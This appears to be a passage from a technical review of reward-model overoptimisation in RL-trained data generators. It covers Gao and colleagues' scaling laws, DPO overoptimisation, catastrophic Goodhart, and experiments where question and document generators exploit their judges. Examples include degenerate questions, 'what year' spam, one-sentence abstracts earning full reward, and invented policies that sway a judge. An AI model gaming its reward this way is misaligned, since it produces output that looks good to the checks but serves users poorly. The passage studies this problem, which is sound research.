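If the test finds a serious flaw, the publisher can block it with a rule or retrain the judge, but then has to repeat the calculation. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had dominated a run, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later. Even without blocking, a second flaw sometimes replaced the first during training. In each case, the judge accepted the second flaw more often than the first, and the model was still producing it occasionally.

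A test before training can't find every flaw, because exposure covers only flaws that someone has listed and that the untrained generator already produces. The invented refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues combined several tricks and became effective only after 700 steps or more, so a sample from the starting model would probably not have contained them. The publisher can partly make up for this by repeating the test on samples from later checkpoints. The generator writes different questions by then, and different flaws in the judge may matter.

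## How far the generator can be pushed before quality falls

No test before training finds every flaw in a judge, so the publisher also has to decide when to stop training. The usual reference for this decision is a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its initial state. The models in that study and in later studies of this question did not write training data.

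### The measurement

Gao and colleagues needed quality scores at many points in many training runs, which would have been too expensive to get from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The training judges, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons, and the rest served as a test set. Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each training judge, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold judge.

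They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Let *R* be the gain in the gold judge's score, in standard deviations. Two formulas fitted the results:

PPO: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*)

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (*a* − *b* *d*)

The coefficients *a* and *b*, which Gao and colleagues write as α and β, differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, *a* describes how fast quality rises and *b* how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The PPO formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

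The training judge's own score showed no such turn. It kept rising, eventually about in proportion to *d*.

### Where the peak lies

The PPO curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is

*R*′(*d*) = *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*

which is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. The peak is therefore at

*d*\* = exp( *a*/*b* − 1 )

At this point *a* − *b* log *d*\* equals *b*, so the gain at the peak is *b* × *d*\*.

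With invented coefficients *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 0.4, the gain peaks at *d*\* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL divergence of 20 nats, where it is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79 standard deviations. A slightly better judge, with *b* = 0.35, would move the peak to 41 nats and raise the gain there to 2.24 standard deviations.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with *b* = 0.4 | Gain with *b* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
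| 5 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
| 80 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 150 | −0.03 | 1.51 |

The curve has the same shape around its peak for all coefficients. At *c* times the peak distance, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence, the model keeps a share *c* × (1 − log *c*) of the peak gain. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 95% of the gain, and stopping at twice the peak's keeps 92%. At four times, 61% is left, and at 7.4 times the whole gain is lost. So if the publisher is unsure where the peak is, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

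A publisher could also use the formula to forecast when quality will peak. Dividing it by *d* gives *R*/*d* = *a* − *b* log *d*, so two measurements of true quality are enough to calculate both coefficients. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* is roughly proportional to steps and the formula keeps its form if steps replace *d*. In the publisher's invented training run, the teachers' grade had risen 1.1 points from its starting value by step 100 and 1.4 points by step 300. With *d* measured in hundreds of steps, *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 0.58, which puts the peak near step 250. Real grades are noisy, so a useful forecast would need more than two checkpoints.

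### The KL cost of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from *n* alone. Let *u* be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random output, *u* is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1), and log *u* averages −1/*n*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density:

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

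Choosing the best of 16 questions therefore costs 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats, and the best of 60,000 costs about 10.

The calculation assumes that outputs never repeat. If they do, the true value is lower, which is why *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. Suppose a generator has collapsed so far that it writes only two different questions for a prompt, each half the time. Best-of-16 then almost always returns the better one, and the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound, which uses the reference model's probability *ε* of the chosen output:

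log( (1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ) / *ε* )

With *ε* = 0.5 and *n* = 16, this gives the correct 0.69. For long texts that rarely repeat, it is too high by (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the simple formula is better there.

These KL figures can't be compared with those for PPO, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide to the limit for another. Best-of-n would need over a billion samples per prompt to reach 20 nats, but a PPO run at 20 nats has not applied that much selection. PPO also changes the model in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal judge scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold score.

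One example shows the effect of selecting answers with a weak judge. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the training judge had 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which the training judge scored far higher than the sponge and the gold judge scored far lower. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold judge scored it slightly above the sponge. The gold judge clearly makes mistakes too, although averages over many questions are smoother.

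### Larger judges and more comparisons

With PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for judges of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the judge grew. A larger judge therefore didn't speed up early training much, but it moved the peak further out and raised it, as in the second column of gains in the table.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, but 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. At one minute each, 2,000 comparisons would take teachers 33 hours, and in this experiment that many made the judge only slightly better than guessing.

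The threshold may be different for a publisher. Teachers' labels contain noise, unlike the gold judge's, but current judges start from much better language models than the GPT-3 models of 2022. Gao and colleagues also found that larger judges don't pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, but they note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

Retraining the judge should also help, according to the PPO formula. If the generator covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, each with a judge trained on fresh comparisons, the predicted gain grows by *b* × *d* × log *k*. With the invented coefficients and *d* = 4.48, two stages would add 1.24 standard deviations. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

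They also found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the gain is at most

*σ* × √( 2 × min( *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) ) )

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed and *M* the number of comparisons. The factor *p* is the probability that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt, so it describes how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

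The formula combines two limits. The first is that moving *K* nats away from the reference model can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most *σ*√(2*K*), which is why quality at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The second comes from the data: in this model, comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, so the best strategy is to choose among those that were. There are at most 2*M* of them, and the best of *n* normal draws is on average at most *σ*√(2 log *n*) above the mean.

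With *p* = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2*pM*) is 9.9, so raising the KL divergence above 9.9 nats brings no further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit on the gain by 11%, from 4.45*σ* to 4.94*σ*, and takes 1,500 more hours of teachers' time. If *p* is 0.01, the same increase in comparisons raises the limit by 20%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the smallest judge on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. A curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variance, a curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, and a curve in √*M* explained 80.3%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast. The pattern held when simulated noise made a third of the labels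 wrong, although the fit was less close.

Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train one against these judges. PPO uses more KL divergence for the same effect, so 9.9 nats would be a poor target for a PPO run. The theory also covers only how many comparisons to collect. It assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their quality, and Aouad and colleagues leave to future work how to choose which outputs to compare as results come in.

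### Training without a separate judge

A publisher might hope to avoid the problem by using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a judge. As derived earlier, the score is related to the optimal model by *s*(*y*) = *β* log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) plus a constant. DPO uses this relation to replace the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with the model's own log-ratio, scaled by *β*.

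*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that direct alignment algorithms overoptimise too. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty weights. As the allowed KL divergence grew, the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Runs with a loose limit were often best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula.

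The cause is a gap in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible questions, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model. One teacher preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and no teacher compared C with either. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, whatever the probability of C. A generator that writes A and B 50% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem of this type, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

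The implicit scores of smaller models followed summary length more closely. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop overoptimisation.

### Larger and smaller generators

Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same judge. The larger model started out better and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between judge score and gold score. The researchers had expected the larger model to overfit the judge sooner.

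Later results differ on whether larger models overoptimise more. Rafailov and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while their largest model overoptimised much less. In the story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, larger models declined sooner when the judge reasoned before answering. With a 4B judge, the 8B writer peaked around step 130 and the 4B writer around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 steps. With a judge that answered immediately, the 8B writer was still improving at step 450. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites evidence from other reinforcement learning tasks that more capable agents often reach higher proxy rewards and lower true ones.

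Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, while the other two studies measured KL divergence, and a larger model may diverge more in each step. In DPO, the same model is both generator and judge, so Rafailov and colleagues could not enlarge one without the other. Their result may just be another case of larger judges being harder to exploit.

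Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple model to 16 of their runs to compare the value of a larger generator with that of a larger judge. For judges that answered immediately, each doubling of the generator's size was associated with 176 more rating points, and each doubling of the judge's size with 136. Because the judge runs only during training, while the generator has to write the whole dataset, using a larger judge may improve quality with less compute.

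### What the KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one experiment, which varied its weight. A larger penalty made the model settle closer to the reference model, which had the same effect on quality as stopping earlier. At a given distance from the reference model, a larger penalty raised the judge score but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

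*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) seems to contradict them. With an ordinary reward model, training with KL regularisation gave a much better model than training without it. But both results can be true. A model trained to the end without a penalty may finish far beyond its peak, and then anything that holds it back will help, including stopping early. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance, where that advantage disappears. (The penalty was unnecessary in the 2025 work once the reward model had learned to score unfamiliar answers low.)

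A penalty can also stop the model from improving too soon. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty weights in online DPO for 260 steps. The gold rating peaked at about 378 with the largest weight, 0.1, and reached 1,122 with the smallest, 0.002. In preliminary runs by Xu and colleagues, a larger penalty did not stop reward hacking. Together, these results give little reason to rely on the penalty to maintain quality. Saving checkpoints and choosing among them by true quality should serve the same purpose.

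A data generator's downstream utility probably peaks before its true quality does, so even the checkpoint with the highest true quality may come too late. Raychev and colleagues found that when a 4B writer's gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. The gold judge compared stories one pair at a time, so its rating didn't reflect this repetition.

### Why the curve turns

Noise in the judge doesn't explain the fall in quality. If the noise *Z* is normally distributed and independent of true quality *Q*, it only scales down every gain by the same factor, Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*Z*)). If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise one of 0.5, the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so questions that score 3 points above the mean are on average 2.4 points above it in true quality.

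Gao and colleagues discuss Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways in which a measure fails once it becomes a target. One, regressional Goodhart, is selecting for noise. Another, causal Goodhart, occurs when the judge rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, like the clinical stories in the exam example. Both make the real gain smaller than the gain in the judge's score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, the problem described earlier of outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. They think larger judges have a smaller *b* because those judges are more robust to such outputs.

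In adversarial Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. The made-up usage policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment come close to adversarial Goodhart. The gold score rose along with the judge score in that experiment, so a curve of gold scores would not have shown a fall.

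The fall doesn't require a bias towards bad outputs. A small example from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, needs only errors that are larger for some outputs than for others. Let true quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores very good and very bad questions exactly, but for questions within 1 point of the average it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its error averages zero at every level of quality. Selecting questions by their score then gives these averages:

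| Judge score above | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| no selection | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Quality rises and then falls, much as in the experiments. Only 0.13% of all questions have a true quality above 3, but about 5% are ordinary questions whose scores noise has raised above 3, and these outnumber the excellent ones. As the threshold rises without limit, average quality tends to 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, and not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. It approaches 1 so slowly that it is still only about 0.41 at a threshold of 6.

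### Judges with extreme errors

The main result of Kwa and colleagues concerns judges that occasionally make enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose a judge scores one output in *x*³ above *x*, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A generator could write such outputs once in 1,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference model. The average score would rise by at least 1 point, for a KL divergence of about

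0.001 × log( 0.001 / 10⁻⁹ ) = 0.014 nats

If the generator instead wrote outputs that score above a million, once in a million times, the average would rise by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. The more extreme the error, the smaller the divergence needed, so no KL penalty can prevent this. True quality would hardly change, because almost all outputs would be the same as before. With a light tail, where one output in *e*ˣ scores above *x*, the same rise would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however extreme the outputs are.

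Kwa and colleagues prove that such generators exist for any heavy-tailed score, but training may not find them. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concluded that one should optimise cautiously when errors are heavy-tailed and without restraint when they are light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that whether optimising too far is merely useless or does harm depends on the tail.

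The scores of real reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, but the ones they found were so improbable that writing the best one 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

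Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so if their judges' errors were light-tailed too, those errors can't have been independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, as in the small example, though they can't rule out that these judges had heavier-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption of independence, but finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when quality and error are both light-tailed. The small example has light tails and still shows a fall, so the answer probably depends on which kind of dependence one allows and how one measures the effect. A commenter on the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that without independence one can predict "effectively nothing" about real cases.

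For heavy tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more strongly. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the sum of *p*(*y*)²/*p*₀(*y*) over all outputs. In the example above, it is 6.9 nats for the outputs that score above 1,000 and 13.8 nats for those above a million, so the penalty now grows as the errors become more extreme. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits score inflation, for tails somewhat lighter than the one in the example.

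A judge that grades exam questions from 1 to 10 can't produce a score of 1,000, so the publisher doesn't need this protection against extreme scores. Errors that depend on quality are the more likely problem, and a bounded scale doesn't prevent them. In the invented training run, the teachers' grade fell by more than a point even though no question scored above 10.

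## What happened when data generators were trained this way

Five experiments come close to the publisher's plan. In each, researchers used reinforcement learning and at least one learned judge to train a model that writes questions, documents or research ideas, then evaluated the outputs by another method. In all five, the generator learned to exploit at least one version of the reward. In four, a different judge or an added constraint led to real improvement. Researchers trained student models on the generated text only in the two experiments on documents.

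### Question writers from 2019 and 2020

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained a small recurrent network to read a passage with a marked answer and write a comprehension question for that answer. They first trained it to imitate human questions, then added REINFORCE, a simpler predecessor of PPO without clipping, while continuing the imitation training. REINFORCE raises the probability of an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, which here was a running average.

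Three judges scored the questions. A language model gave higher rewards to questions with lower perplexity, a measure of fluency. A question-answering model gave higher rewards to questions for which it found the marked answer. A discriminator estimated the probability that a person had written the question, and in some runs it kept learning as the generator changed. The table shows how the automatic measures changed during reinforcement learning.

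| Reward | Question-answering score | Perplexity (lower is better) | Share of questions that fooled the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | +1.5 |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | +5.4 |
| Both | +2.0 | −16.3 | +2.9 |
| Fixed discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | +2.5 |
| Adaptive discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | +10.8 |
| Both models and adaptive discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | +10.0 |

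Training on each reward improved the measure it was based on, but some of the generated questions were absurd. One passage named John and Charles Wesley as founders of the Methodist church and added "(anglicans)" after their names. The generator trained only on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" This is hardly a question, but it points to the right place in the passage, which was enough for the question-answering model. The generator trained on the language-model reward kept repeating a phrase about the writings of the church's founders, presumably because each repetition was easy to predict.

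Combining the two rewards prevented the worst of this in the automatic scores, but people still rated the model's questions lower after reinforcement learning than before it. Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5. Average fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and average relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. Human-written questions scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance.

With the adaptive discriminator added, the generator scored 2.89 for fluency and 2.82 for relevance. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator had not learned a useful distinction between generated and real questions. However, the workers did not rate a generator trained on the discriminator alone, so the ratings show only that adding it did not fix the problems with the other two rewards.

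The question-answering score correlated with the workers' relevance ratings at 0.439, and the language model's score correlated with their fluency ratings at 0.355. The scores accounted for about 19% and 13% of the variance in those ratings. They could identify the worst questions but hardly distinguished mediocre ones from good ones, so Hosking and Riedel suggested using them to filter or rerank questions instead of training on them.

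A year later, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, found a reward that did help. Their generator was also a recurrent network, but its questions had to combine several facts from the source text. They again used a language model to judge fluency and a question-answering model to judge whether a question had an answer. The third judge was a classifier that estimated the probability *P* that a question was relevant to the text. An output's advantage under the relevance reward was, apart from a tiny constant,

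−log(1 − *P*) − log 2

This is zero at *P* = 0.5, 1.61 at 0.9, and −0.59 at 0.1. The reward for a question the classifier confidently rates as good is therefore much larger than the penalty for one it rates as equally bad. Xie and colleagues chose this scale because most of the generator's samples scored low. The scale also makes the classifier's confident mistakes more harmful.

The answerability reward used the same formula, but *P* came from the question-answering model, which predicts where in the text the answer starts and ends. *P* was the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the start and end of its top answer. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, *P* is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. *P* therefore measures the model's confidence in its top answer, which may be wrong.

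Workers then rated questions for 200 documents without knowing which generator had written each question. They judged relevance and answerability only for readable questions, so the last column combines the two before it to give the share of all questions that were both readable and answerable.

| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Unreadable | Answerable, if readable | Readable and answerable |
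|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 11.8% | 67% | 59% |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 10.7% | 61% | 54% |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 4.4% | 70% | 67% |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 11.0% | 46% | 41% |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 10.0% | 53% | 48% |

The relevance reward improved all three ratings. Most of the improvement came from the generator writing fewer unreadable questions. Those questions automatically got the lowest fluency rating, and excluding them, average fluency was 4.38 before reinforcement learning and 4.39 after it.

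Training with the answerability reward raised the judge's score, but people could answer far fewer of the questions. "What year" questions rose from 11.2% to 45.0% of the total, apparently because the question-answering model had seen many questions about dates and had learned to answer them with high confidence. One high-scoring question about a book read "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" The judge gave a low score to a sensible question about which organisation published the magazine that a certain editor had worked for.

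With all three rewards, the answerability score rose even more than with the answerability reward alone, and relevance fell below its starting value, so the bad judge cancelled much of the good judge's benefit.

### Why the relevance judge helped

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, rewards from a question-answering model did harm, and the language-model reward helped little or not at all. The main difference is that Hosking and Riedel had no judge like the other study's relevance classifier.

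That classifier's training data probably explain its success. For each human question, Xie and colleagues made three bad ones: one about another document, one with a name that did not occur in the document, and one with the wrong name from the same document. Question generators at the time often named things absent from the source, so the classifier had learned to reject a kind of mistake that the generator made. By contrast, the question-answering model had learned to find answers to human questions. It scored 83.4 out of 100 on held-out human questions, but that score is weak evidence of how it handles garbled ones.

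Hosking and Riedel's discriminator complicates this explanation, because it also trained on bad questions, written by the generator. But those questions could differ from human ones in many ways, and a discriminator can use any of these differences to tell the two apart. When Xie and colleagues changed only a name in a human question, their classifier had to compare the question with the document to notice the error. This may be why their classifier learned something useful and Hosking and Riedel's didn't, although no experiment has tested this directly.

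Xie and colleagues argue that a reward helps if it agrees with human ratings. The relevance score rose with each level of the workers' relevance rating, while the median answerability score was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. They recommend checking this agreement before using a reward. Their workers rated questions from generators already trained on these rewards, so the sample included the flaws that training had spread. The advice therefore need not conflict with later experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which agreement on a fixed test set did not predict exploitation. A publisher could get a sample like Xie and colleagues' from a short trial run.

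Both studies also kept training on human questions during reinforcement learning, but this didn't prevent exploitation. Some of the results may not apply to current models. The relevance reward helped mostly by reducing the number of unreadable questions, and even small language models now rarely write those, so the reward could achieve less today.

### Texts that resemble private documents

The experiment by Xu and colleagues is closer to the publisher's situation because it used PPO and a 3-billion-parameter generator, and tested the data by training student models on it. They trained GPT-2 as the student on 2,000 generated texts (700 for the meeting transcripts) and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in real private texts. The table shows the runs without privacy noise.

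| Kind of text | Average similarity to private texts, before and after training | GPT-2 accuracy: untrained generator's data | GPT-2 accuracy: trained generator's data | GPT-2 accuracy: real private texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 0.44 → 0.47 | 33.0% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| News articles | 0.27 → 0.35 | 33.5% | 33.6% | 39.1% |
| Chat logs | 0.27 → 0.30 | 33.0% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 0.32 → 0.37 | 24.0% | 33.0% | 47.0% |

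Training the generator closed 72% of the gap between its data and real texts for medical abstracts, 68% for chat logs and 39% for meeting transcripts. For news articles it closed about 1%, although the judge's similarity score rose the most for them. In the runs with privacy noise, the news articles' similarity score rose to between 0.33 and 0.35, but GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 32.8% to 33.9%, which was again little or no gain.

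The large gains for chat logs and transcripts may come partly from the format. For these texts, the reward also included the number of words in each speaker's turn and the overlap in vocabulary with the private texts. A student model can improve by learning to expect short questions and long answers, without learning much about the subject.

### What the quality gate prevented

Similarity was only one part of the reward. As described earlier, a text with too low a rating from GPT-4o got a reward of zero, and so did a news article or medical abstract that missed its target length by too much. Xu and colleagues removed this gate in one experiment. (The caption of their results names the meeting transcripts, but the text and the numbers belong to the medical abstracts.)

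| Medical abstracts | Average similarity | GPT-2 accuracy | BERT-small accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.44 | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained with the gate | 0.47 | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Trained without the gate | 0.56 | 36.9% | 16.3% |

Without the gate, similarity rose four times as much as with it, but both students learned less. BERT-small, the smaller student, did worse than when trained on the untrained generator's data. GPT-2 still did better than with the untrained generator's data, so the generator had also learned something useful from the reward.

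The similarity of 0.56 is suspicious because the real private abstracts have an average similarity to the collection of only 0.54. By the judge's measure, the generated abstracts were more typical of the collection than real ones, as one would expect when the reward is highest for a text in the middle of the collection. The distance between the overall distributions of real and generated texts, which should be small, hardly changed (0.46 with the gate and 0.45 without it), so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

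In Xu and colleagues' preliminary runs, a larger KL penalty did not stop reward hacking. It also kept the generator from moving closer to the private texts, so it was not a substitute for the gate.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the gate helped. Removing the gate removed both GPT-4o's rating and the length check, and the rating itself covered general quality. Xu and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a text follows its prompt, but they asked GPT-4o about helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

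### Noisy judges and larger judges

The privacy noise provides an accidental test of how much random error a judge can have. Xu and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the similarity reward, with a standard deviation of

*σ* × *c* × √*s* / *N*

where *σ* is the noise multiplier, *c* the limit on the similarity between two texts, *s* the number of texts in a batch and *N* the number of private documents. Under the strictest privacy setting, this comes to 0.003 for the medical abstracts. For the meeting transcripts, which had only 725 private documents, it is

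29.98 × 0.8 × √128 / 725 = 0.37

This is about as large as the average similarity itself. The transcripts' similarity still rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and GPT-2 reached 33.4%, compared with 33.0% without noise. Random errors largely cancel out over 100 cycles with 128 texts each, whereas a consistent preference for the wrong kind of text would add up. The gate had no added noise, so it may have produced some of the improvement.

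The size of the judge did matter. Xu and colleagues trained the generator of medical abstracts with three different judges, all embedding models from the same family. BERT-small, trained on the resulting data, reached an accuracy of 16.9% with the smallest judge (0.5 billion parameters), 17.5% with the middle one (1.5 billion) and 18.5% with the largest (7 billion). The untrained generator's data also gave 16.9%, so training against the smallest judge brought essentially no benefit for this student.

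A larger generator also helped. On news articles, BERT-small reached 13.7% with data from the 3-billion-parameter generator and 14.3% with data from a 7-billion-parameter one. About two-thirds of this difference existed before reinforcement learning, when the figures were 13.1% and 13.5%.

### Abstracts that match a list of attributes

*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained an even smaller generator, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It wrote biology abstracts or clinical notes from a list of eight attributes, which for an abstract included the field, organism, experimental method, data type and sample size. The generator first learned from private texts, with added noise to limit what it could reveal about any one of them. The noise made it worse at following the list. On the biology abstracts, its texts matched 66% of the requested attributes without noise and 53% with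 it.

Hu and colleagues used PPO to fix this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read each text and chose a value for every attribute, and the reward was the share of these values that matched the request. The generator got better at following the list, but its texts stopped resembling real abstracts. One output was a single sentence about the brains of fruit-fly larvae, while real abstracts average around 300 tokens. The sentence earned the full reward because it mentioned or implied all eight requested attributes.

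The list of requested attributes didn't require an abstract of normal length, and a longer one might have scored lower. One attribute was that the abstract should mention no specific disease, and each extra sentence could mention one or lead the judge to assign a different field or method. PPO's KL penalty, with an initial weight of 0.2, did not prevent the collapse. An exam generator could fail in the same way if its judge only checked a question's topic, difficulty and format.

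Hu and colleagues measured the collapse with MAUVE, which compares the distributions of real and generated texts in an embedding space. The reward did not use the embedding model. MAUVE scores fell sharply during ordinary PPO training, while the share of matching attributes rose.

### Keeping the generator close to its earlier texts

Hu and colleagues then added a second objective that they call an anchor. Before reinforcement learning, the generator wrote nine texts for each of 50,000 lists of attributes, and the judge selected the best of each nine. During PPO, the generator also trained to imitate these selected texts:

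total loss = PPO loss + *γ* × imitation loss

For the biology abstracts, the weight *γ* fell steadily from 2 to 0.5. The anchor texts match their lists better than average but still look like abstracts, because they come from the generator before PPO changed it. By the best-of-n formula, selecting the best of nine shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 9 − 8/9, or 1.3 nats.

With the anchor, the generator followed its lists about as well as after ordinary PPO, and almost as well as the generator trained without privacy noise. MAUVE stayed high. Imitating the selected texts without PPO gave less control, so reinforcement learning helped. Selecting the texts also helped, since an anchor made of unselected texts worked less well.

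It is unclear why this anchor worked when imitating human questions had failed in the 2019 study, because the models, judges and algorithms all differed. One possible reason is that the anchor texts already scored well with the judge, so imitating them conflicted less with raising the judge's score.

A classifier that assigned abstracts to research domains also performed better when trained on data from the anchored generator than on data from the generator before PPO. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was also the judge, labelled both the classifier's training data and the real abstracts used to test it. If Gemini consistently mislabels one field as another, the classifier could learn the same mistake and the test would count it as correct. MAUVE is more independent of the judge, and by that measure the anchor preserved quality but did not clearly improve it.

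Hu and colleagues report a 20% improvement in MAUVE over earlier work. That figure is for their whole system, which first generates realistic combinations of attributes and then writes a text for each. The generator already had high fidelity before any reinforcement learning, so the 20% shouldn't count as an effect of PPO.

Selecting texts without further training might have been enough. The best of nine texts matched over 70% of its attributes on average, compared with 66% for the generator trained without noise. A publisher who needs 20,000 texts could generate nine candidates for each, or 180,000 in total. Hu and colleagues generated 450,000 texts for the anchor alone, then trained for about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Reinforcement learning makes more sense if the generator will be used for a long time, because selection requires generating and judging nine texts for every one kept.

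### Research ideas and the empty answer

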